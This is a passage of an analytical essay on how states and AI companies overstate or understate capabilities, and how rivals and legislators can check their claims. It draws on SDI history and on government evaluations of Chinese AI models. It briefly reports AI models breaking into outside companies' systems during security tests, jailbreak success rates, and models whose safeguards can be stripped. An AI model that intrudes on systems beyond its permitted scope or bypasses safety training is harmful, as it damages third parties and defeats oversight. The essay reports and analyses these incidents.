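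States may also want to keep each other uncertain about whether they have armed. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) finds that they have reason to do this even though it creates a risk of war. If a rival is sure that a state has armed, the rival will offer good terms whether or not the state has spent the money, so the state is tempted to save it. If the rival is sure that the state has not armed, it will demand more, and the state will regret not arming. Neither belief is stable, so the state does best by being unpredictable.

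Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that strong and weak states alike conceal information even when revealing it credibly would take no resources, so the resources needed to prove strength don't seem to be the main obstacle to disclosure. A state may also face two enemies, one inclined to attack if the state looks weak and the other inclined to strike early if it is growing strong. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* sets out conditions under which such a state keeps both enemies uncertain about its capacity. An AI company is in a milder version of the same position if its investors would leave when it looked weak and its regulators would step in when it looked strong.

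States' most serious reason to understate AI progress is the danger of attack. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro describes work in which rivals would attack a state if they saw it making an investment large enough to shift the balance of power quickly. A state that expects this will not invest openly, but it may invest if it thinks it can keep the project secret.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied similar reasoning to AI, predicting that states would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominating the world with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a state that expected sabotage would rationally understate its progress. China, for example, might spread false information to make the United States underestimate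 Chinese AI.

This argument works well for a government project that doesn't need customers, but less well for companies that publish their models, as DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025. Even then, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that R1 had surprised them, which suggests that a developer can be underrated without trying to be.

Companies have more to fear from regulators than from sabotage. According to a marketing blog (Reyzer 2026, *AI Regulatory Risk, ChatGPT Ads and llms.txt Truth*), the United States Commerce Department pressed Anthropic in June 2026 to take two of its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline worldwide. Chinese companies face a similar problem with export controls, because unexpectedly good results could prompt American officials to look for smuggled chips or tighten the rules.

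### When each incentive wins

A developer is likely to overstate its AI when it needs money or support soon from people who can't check its claims, and when anyone alarmed by those claims can do little in response. It is likely to understate its AI when a rival could still copy, counter or stop the work, or when a regulator is about to decide what to do about it.

A state has reason to hide an AI project while it is vulnerable to sabotage. Once the system works and would survive an attack, the state may want everyone to know about it, since a capability deters only those who believe it exists. A company may similarly boast before selling shares and play down its capabilities before a regulatory hearing, although investors and regulators can each read what it told the other.

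Companies that sell to the public will probably overstate their AI more often than they understate it, because they can't sell a product that nobody knows about. Concealment is more likely in government projects and for models that companies use only internally.

### Threat inflation

Overstating a rival's strength usually carries a smaller penalty than overstating one's own. Customers and shareholders have little reason to sue someone for overrating another company's system. If the threat never appears, whoever warned of it can say that the response to the warning prevented it.

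In the late 1950s, many American experts thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages". A 1961 intelligence estimate found only four Soviet long-range missiles, while the United States had about forty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. The US Air Force, which stood to receive many of the new American missiles, had helped produce estimates of several hundred Soviet missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, had doubted the gap but had little influence.

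Not everyone makes this mistake out of self-interest. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, sincerely believed in the missile gap and later deeply regretted his part in the response to it.

The Bulletin article, from 2022, also criticised exaggerated warnings in Washington of an "AI gap" with China, since the United States and its allies still led in chips, research and talent. Claims of a close race had more behind them after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but different companies drew the conclusions that suited them:

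- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. Amodei played down the surprise and argued for stronger controls on chip exports to China.
- OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. In the same document it asked for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train on copyrighted material.
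- Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race". Nvidia wanted to sell more chips there, and soon issued a softer statement that China was just behind.
- In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. It argued that their progress was therefore not evidence that export controls had failed.

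Nvidia had reason to portray China as strong and the export controls as futile. Anthropic supported the controls and had reason to make China's progress look less independent. OpenAI benefited from a race close enough to justify concessions, though its description of the gap was reasonable.

None of these interests shows that a claim was false. Outsiders could test DeepSeek's published models and judge how close they were. Huang's original statement was a forecast that nobody could check at the time and that Nvidia could revise within hours.

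### Are warnings about a company's own models boasts?

Some critics say AI companies also exaggerate when they warn that their own products are dangerous. In September 2026 Uljan Sharka, chief executive of the European AI company Domyn, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety. In *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, VandeHei (2026) reports Sharka's claims that AI had reached a plateau and that the companies trained their models to behave alarmingly. On this account, talk of doom props up the companies' valuations before they sell shares and gives them time to build AI that matches the hype. The companies replied that their fears came from private tests and from models Sharka had never seen.

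Sharka sells a competing product. Its claim of a plateau is wrong, because FrontierMath scores have risen since late 2024. But a company can exaggerate a technology that is improving quickly, so the accusation about motives needs a separate answer.

Other critics' arguments don't depend on a plateau. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who talk of extinction present their own work as supremely important and in need of enormous investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, thinks that stories of "rogue" AI impress potential investors. Serazio makes the more moderate argument that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, because people assume that a technology able to end civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as email.

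Critics have a better case against some announcements. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into an outside company's systems during a security test. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced similar incidents less than two weeks earlier. In a deliberately mocking article, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta*, Bordoloi (2026) notes that Meta didn't name the company or say how long the breach lasted, and quotes a security adviser who thought Meta was trying to share OpenAI's publicity.

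InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an American magazine column, reports that security experts blamed such incidents more on OpenAI's carelessness than on any independence of the model. If they were right, calling the model "rogue" made poor security look like evidence of a powerful product.

Defenders answer that people with nothing to sell have the same fears. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or higher. Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Some employees have also risked or given up a lot of money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo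 left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but much weaker evidence that any particular claim is accurate, because a person can honestly fear future AI and still overstate what a current model did in a test.

Defenders also argue that the warnings are bad for business. *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (Axios, 2026) suggests that companies may regret their talk of changing the world when they have to win over a hostile public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share-sale filing lists regulatory intervention and reputational damage among the possible results of developing models faster than it can make them safe. A company gives up more by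 holding back a product, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, than by issuing a warning.

Anthropic's S-1 filing contains evidence both for and against the view that its warnings are marketing. It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX's filing used 38 of more than 250. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and a long list helps protect them from lawsuits, so the length is not good evidence of a marketing plan. But the founders' letter in the same filing says Anthropic was created in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers, and for investors who accept that description, the danger is a reason to buy shares.

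Whether a warning hurts a company depends partly on whose AI it is about. A warning about AI in general may lead to rules that bind every company, and large companies can more easily afford to comply than small ones. A warning about one named model exposes its maker to scrutiny from regulators and worried customers, but that maker also gets all the publicity.

Most of these warnings are probably sincere, and many probably help sales as well. Neither sincerity nor a sales benefit settles whether a company has exaggerated what a model did. In Meta's case, outsiders would learn far more from a detailed account of the breach, including the model's instructions and tools and the safeguards that failed, than from an argument about Meta's motives.

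## How a rival can judge a claim it cannot check

A competitor can't make Meta publish a full account of what its model did, and a foreign government can't make a laboratory open its test records. Both have to judge the claim from outside, knowing that whoever made it may have wanted to influence them. Soviet scientists were in this position when they assessed SDI.

### Why bare claims carry little information

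A claim is cheap talk if it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things.

Suppose a developer's capability lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and a rival considers every value equally likely. The developer wants the rival to act as if the capability were 10 points higher than it is. The rival can't believe a precise number, because the developer would inflate it. The developer can credibly convey only whether its capability is above or below 30. If it says "below", the rival assumes the midpoint, 15, and if it says "above", the rival assumes 65. A developer at exactly 30 wants the rival to assume 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so it doesn't care which it says. A weaker developer does better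 by saying "below" and a stronger one by saying "above", so both tell the truth.

If the developer wanted to seem more than 25 points stronger than it was, even this vague message would carry no information. Competitors in a race often have a still greater incentive to exaggerate, because they want to look as strong as possible.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon applied similar reasoning to states. War is costly, so two states that agreed on who would win could usually find a settlement that both preferred to fighting. Each state knows its own strength best, but announcing it wouldn't convince the other, because a weak state would make the same announcement to get better terms. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, one of Fearon's examples, Russian leaders expected an easy victory, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at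 once. Japan could not have explained this estimate to Russia without giving away its plans.

How much a rival can learn from a costly signal depends less on its total cost than on how much harder or more expensive it is to send without the capability. A lavish launch event costs a developer the same whether its model is weak or strong, so a rival learns little about the model from it. A developer with a strong model loses little by letting the rival's own experts choose the test, apart from any secrets they learn, but such a test would expose a weak model.

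### How far evidence should change a belief

Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a competitor has some capability. Out of 100 competitors like this one, 20 would have it and 80 would not. If 90 percent of the 20 claim to have it, they make 18 true claims. If 60 percent of the 80 also claim to have it, they make 48 false ones. Only 18 of the 66 claims are true, so a rival that hears one should raise its estimate from 20 percent to about 27 percent.

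In general, if *f* is the chance that a competitor without the capability would produce the same evidence, the new estimate is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *f*)

| Evidence | Chance that a competitor without the capability would produce it (*f*) | Rival's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A bare claim | 60% | 27% |
| A demonstration, which it might have staged | 20% | 53% |
| A pass in an independent test | 5% | 82% |

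The rival has to estimate *f*, and deception works by making that estimate too low. If Soviet observers had thought the Pentagon had a 5 percent chance of being able to fake a hit, when the real chance was 20 percent, they would have been 82 percent sure instead of 53 percent.

A rival can also be misled if it treats repeated demonstrations as independent. Two independent demonstrations would raise its estimate to about 84 percent. But if a developer that staged the first could stage the second in the same way, the second adds almost nothing, and the estimate should stay near 53 percent.

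The lack of a pass on the independent test is weaker evidence against a developer's capability if some capable developers prefer to hide their strength. If nearly every capable developer would take and pass the test, the lack of a pass should cut the rival's estimate that the developer is capable from 20 percent to about 3. If only 30 percent would do so, because the rest want secrecy, the estimate should fall only to about 16.

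A rival may also sensibly prepare for a claimed capability even if it thinks the claim is probably false. If preparing costs $10 billion and being caught unprepared would cost $40 billion, preparing is worthwhile whenever the claim has more than a 25 percent chance of being true. In the example above, a bare claim would be just enough to justify preparing.

### What Soviet scientists concluded about SDI

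Soviet experts knew the physics and had tried to build similar weapons. Skif, a Soviet project to put an anti-satellite laser in orbit, began in 1976 and still had no suitable laser in 1984, according to Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* The paper examines documents kept by a senior Communist Party defence adviser.

Shortly after Reagan's speech, the Soviet Military Industrial Commission asked a group of scientists, officers and industry representatives to assess directed-energy weapons. The plasma physicist Evgeny Velikhov chaired the group, which concluded that even prototypes were unlikely to be deployed before about 2000. Velikhov and colleagues also organised a separate group that worked with American scientists and published its reports. The Soviet military did its own studies as well.

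The scientists also asked how the Soviet Union could defeat a shield that did work. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) describes several of their answers. Spinning a missile spreads a laser's heat over its whole surface. Faster-burning engines give the defence less time to attack the missile while it is easiest to see, and decoys give the defence too many targets later. Podvig found that most of the countermeasures the Soviet government later planned used proven technology and were relatively inexpensive.

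This was a good way to judge a claim that nobody could check. The scientists didn't need to know whether an American test was honest, because even a genuine hit on one cooperative target would not have shown that the system could cope with hundreds of missiles designed to evade it. Their inference from Soviet failures was the weak point, since American engineers might succeed where Soviet ones had not.

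### Why the advice did not settle Soviet policy

Soviet weapons builders stood to gain from taking SDI seriously. The Ministry of General Machine Building, which was responsible for missiles and spacecraft, wanted a vigorous space programme to match SDI, and one of its design bureaus had already drawn up plans for armed space stations. Westwick adds that the ministry's own analysis institute was a leading source of alarming theories about SDI. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved a large set of research programmes that the defence industry had proposed.

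The sceptical reports may even have helped the industry. They recommended more research on directed energy, which was reasonable advice from scientists who thought the technology was distant but possible. A ministry seeking money could quote that recommendation and leave out the estimate of how long the technology would take.

The military worried instead that a laser able to destroy a rising missile might also hit targets on the ground almost instantly. Soviet officials therefore spoke of "space-strike weapons" rather than using SDI's official name. Some scientists who doubted the shield shared this concern. A 1984 report from a group led by the physicist Roald Sagdeev and the defence analyst Andrei Kokoshin had a chapter on attacking the ground from space, and it warned that beam weapons would be especially effective for blinding command centres in a first strike.

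American analysts also took seriously the idea that SDI weapons could be used for attack. In 1985 Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, of the think tank R&D Associates, calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could burn a city in minutes. Physicists advising the State Department replied in March 1986 that such attacks were feasible but much less effective than nuclear weapons. Reagan assured Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, that SDI had no such purpose. But Gorbachev could learn little from this assurance, since a government planning a first strike would have given it too. He had already written to Reagan that states judge a weapon by its capabilities, not by public statements about its mission.

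Soviet leaders also respected American ingenuity. The United States had repeatedly produced weapons that the Soviet Union then had to match, from the atomic bomb to the cruise missile. Soviet leaders therefore started with a high estimate of the chance that SDI would work, and a sceptical report needed stronger evidence to persuade them.

Gorbachev saw the danger of overreacting. In March 1986 he asked his advisers whether they should be so afraid of SDI, and spoke of overcoming "our obsession with it". Sagdeev later said, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it." By the end of 1987 Gorbachev was telling Reagan that SDI was a waste of money and probably wouldn't work, which is roughly what the scientists had been saying for years. In the meantime, Soviet planners had prepared detailed countermeasures and Gorbachev had replaced much of the Defence Ministry's leadership. Westwick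 notes that Soviet negotiators still kept raising SDI until 1989.

The Soviet Union had a sound answer to whether the shield would work soon. But its scientists could not rule out other uses of the technology, and its ministries had little reason to drop the issue.

### What a rival can observe in AI

Competitors in AI have much more evidence. A released model is the best evidence because a rival can give it new tasks its maker did not choose. The results show the least the developer can do, since it may have a stronger unreleased model. They don't show whether the developer could have built the model unaided. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, a Chinese model's score is good evidence of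 what the model can do now, but weaker evidence that its maker could take the lead.

Open weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, published for anyone to download. With them, a rival can run the model on its own computers and be sure that the developer hasn't substituted a different version for the test. Publishing weights is also a very strong signal of capability, because a developer without a good model has no good weights to publish. A model available only through the company's servers is harder to test reliably, since the company can change it or add filters at any time.

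Chips and data centres indicate how much computing power a developer has, but not how well it uses that power. Large data centres are hard to hide completely because they are visible from the air and need a great deal of electricity. Chips are easier to move unnoticed. AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that procurement records show Chinese universities with defence links buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips, so an estimate that counted only legal exports would be too low. Analysts also use such inputs for forecasts. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls. Such a forecast is useful for planning, but a test of an actual model should override it.

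Job advertisements and hires show what a company is trying to do, and sometimes which problems it hasn't solved. A company that advertises for chip designers probably wants its own chip, but the advertisement is no evidence that the chip will work.

Prices are harder to interpret. A low price may mean that a model is cheap to run, or that somebody is covering the losses. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money while receiving state investment and subsidised computing. A low price per word also doesn't guarantee a low cost per job, because some models use many more words than others.

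### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the United States government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department.

In September 2025 NIST published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The evaluators also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. When they used it, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models (NIST, 2025).

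The results for DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, show how much a maker's choice of tests can affect a comparison. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. In May, CAISI (2026) reported that on the government's tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The evaluators had chosen their tests before seeing the results. They also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so there was no sign that DeepSeek had invented its numbers.

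In July 2026 the centre tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but on one unpublished software test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, an American model released six months before it. These are some of the scores, in percent:

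| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; unpublished) | 44 | 42 | 61 | 78 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults; public) | 74 | 75 | 87 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 (estimate) | 39 | 48 | 71 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions; public) | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics; public) | 97 | 99 | 97 | 100 |

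The Chinese models almost tie with the American ones in science and mathematics but score well below them on PortBench and the hacking puzzles. One possible reason is that developers trained their models on published questions, deliberately or not. Another is that the easier tests no longer separate good models from better ones, because every score is close to 100. Either way, a company that reports mostly such tests can make a wide gap look small without stating anything false.

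To combine its tests, CAISI uses a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

It then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. The lag in months comes from finding when American models reached the Chinese model's score. This figure is easy to understand, but it averages skills in which the lag may differ greatly.

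### Discounting too much

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, showed how far a single model can depart from the average. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Kimi K3 then beat the leading American models in a test of building web pages. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag.

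Moonshot published unfavorable results for Kimi K3 as well as favorable ones. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm, ranked Kimi K3 third overall.

Cybersecurity tests a week after the launch gave a very different impression. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests by the American centre and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). On the 41 software flaws in ExploitBench, the best American models gained full control of the target program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3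 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, so a defender who heard only that it was "significantly below" the leaders might have underestimated it.

The web-design result was a good reason to stop assuming that China lagged by six to 12 months in general, but it did not prove that China had caught up in everything.

The danger of discounting too much was clearer with Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. In August 2026 the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That could have been a boast presented as caution, and a short delay is a fairly cheap signal. But outside tests largely supported the company:

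- The American centre called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared its ability to build complete attacks with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April.
- Irregular, a private security research firm, found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leaders.
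- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site.

### When the judge has an interest

The American government is a competitor too, which is the obvious objection to its evaluations. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which administers export controls on chips and promotes American technology. When CAISI published the 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on DeepSeek "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The same evaluation measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, a test on which Chinese models were always likely to look worse.

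Chinese readers make a similar objection to American threat assessments. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Washington think tank's report on the dangers of Chinese AI, opens by warning that such threat claims ultimately serve to lobby the American government to suppress China.

A government with a stake in the results might play down Chinese models to discourage companies from adopting them or to show that export controls are working. It might also exaggerate their capabilities to win money or tighter controls. A reader who knows that the evaluator has a stake therefore still can't tell which way to correct its figures.

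The centre's methods are more informative. It downloaded GLM-5.2's public weights, ran them with the developer's recommended settings and used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, which raised those scores by 5 to 10 percent. It also published results awkward for American companies. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive than American ones, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

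Other evaluators' results also agree reasonably well. UK AISI (2026) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leaders in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. Britain is an American ally, so its agreement is less reassuring than a Chinese laboratory's would be, but it has less at stake than the United States in a contest between American and Chinese companies.

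One reservation about CAISI's results is that PortBench, which produced some of the widest gaps, is unpublished. This stops developers from training on the questions, but it also stops Chinese experts from checking whether the test is fair. On the ARC Prize Foundation's partly private reasoning puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79, which provides some support for the gap from outside the government. A second reservation is that CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off. That is the right comparison for a government asking what each country can build, but the public can't use those versions.

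Even a fair measurement competes with other interests for influence on policy, as Velikhov's did. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee told Congress that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, and its first recommendation was to build an American alternative. Its main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview, a model announced five months before the comparison. That gap is hardly different from six months, and it is within the range the British institute had already measured for GLM-5.2. The committee gave a better reason for concern in the same passage, which was that anyone could now download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

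## How legislators can check capability claims

Unlike a rival laboratory, a legislature can summon witnesses, demand documents, withhold money and punish false statements. But it usually learns about a programme from the people who run it, who want it to continue. SDI officials, for example, briefed the committees that set their budget.

Secrecy made claims harder to check. Only members of Congress and staff with the right clearances could ask about classified tests, and even they could ask only about what they had heard of. No committee questioned the Pentagon about its plan to fake a hit until a newspaper reported it in 1993.

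### What Congress could draw on in the 1980s

Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it closed in 1995. In a paper for OTA in April 1984, the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to guide public expectations or national policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, but OTA had outside experts review it and stood by it. Carter could finish within 13 months of Reagan's speech because his argument rested mainly on physics rather than test records.

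A larger OTA study took much longer to reach the public. Congress received a classified version in 1987, but OTA and the Pentagon then argued for months about what to release, and the unclassified version came out in 1988. The study warned of a significant chance that the system's software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. Testing could not rule this out, because no test could reproduce a full Soviet attack.

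The American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, published a study of directed-energy weapons in April 1987, written by a panel with access to classified information. The panel found that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality, and that an informed decision about building one would require a decade or more of further research. The panel finished in 1986, but security review took months, and Congress had voted three annual budgets for SDI before the report came out.

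GAO's audits came later still, because auditors need records of past events. GAO published its findings on overstated interceptor tests in 1992 and on the deception plan in 1994, after the Pentagon had ended SDI.

Some of the most useful criticism came from inside the programme. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) describes a review that the SDI organisation commissioned in 1987. The official responsible had realised that contractors' estimates of how well a defence would work meant little to anyone who didn't understand the computer simulations behind them. The reviewers examined ten simulations and found none completely acceptable as a general evaluation tool. They also concluded that predictions from simulations weren't credible enough to be the sole basis for SDI decisions.

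The organisation funded formal checks of its simulations until 1990, then suspended them because of tight budgets and a changing design. Instead, it and its contractors compared their results with one another. Such comparisons can catch programming mistakes but not an assumption that all the simulations share. These simulations all assumed that each interceptor would work as specified, but Congress mainly needed to know whether the interceptors would work.

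Later missile-defence programmes had similar problems. Boeing and TRW, the contractors for a June 1997 flight test, reported that it had met its main objectives. The Pentagon's project office had relied on Boeing to oversee TRW, which was Boeing's own subcontractor. GAO's review of the test, *Missile Defense* (2002), was published more than four years after the flight.

### The Pentagon's test office

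Congress had also tried to get independent reports from within the Pentagon. In 1983 it created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the military services' tests of new weapons and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The Senate approved the idea 91 to 5, after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

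The office could do little about SDI. It had no permanent director until April 1985. Its main report on a weapon is due only when the weapon is about to enter full production, and no SDI weapon reached that stage.

A legal duty to report independently on weapons tests didn't produce accurate reports, even on the weapons it covered. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) looked at six conventional systems, including a helicopter, a drone and a cruise missile. Every official report to Congress that GAO reviewed contained incomplete or inaccurate statements, and most contained both. The errors consistently made the tests or the weapons look better than the evidence warranted. GAO chose only non-strategic weapons, so its findings don't measure how well the Pentagon reported on SDI.

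Chelimsky (1988), in *Weapons Testing*, told a House panel how the military services had made the tests too easy. They often picked unusually skilled operators, whom GAO called "golden crews". They also used targets that were hotter, slower or easier to find than real ones would be, much as the Army had heated its target in 1984. In one test, a contractor's technician entered the crew's area during a mission and gave advice. The office's director had promised Congress that contractors would not take part in tests again, and the office had monitors on site at the time.

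Some of the exaggeration happened during analysis. Chelimsky described analysts who discarded valid data or lowered the pass mark after collecting the results. One service claimed "vast superiority" for a system that had outperformed its competitors in only two of five mission areas.

GAO thought the law was adequate and asked the Pentagon to apply it better. In later decades the office often criticised major weapons, including missile defences, in public annual reports.

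In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilian posts. It previously had 126 authorised posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that civilian posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026, and that the number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

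Hegseth said the office had redundant functions that the law didn't require, and that cutting them would save $300 million a year. But *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cited unnamed sources who said he had acted partly because the office planned to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's national missile-defence programme.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, including some outside their expertise, and that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO identified a risk but no case of this happening. It adds that some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or completed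 testing. By May 2026 the office still hadn't sent Congress an overdue report on the effects of the cuts.

By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had also removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from the official website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that two Democrats on the armed services committees, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, demanded an explanation. In their letter, they point out that the law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of any report it classifies. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has put copies of the removed reports online.

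An independent office is of limited use to Congress if the department it monitors controls its staff and website. Congress can set minimum staffing by law and publish the office's reports itself.

### Who can see inside an AI company

Legislators who want to know about an unreleased AI model need someone with access to the company that built it. Several arrangements for such access began in the second half of 2026.

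The best documented arrangement is at Anthropic. In October the company announced that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. The company wants outsiders to see that material and report their conclusions.

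Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Even when evaluators have high access, redaction can keep important evidence from readers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first large assessment under high access, METR states that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than it had described three weeks earlier. Anthropic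 said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

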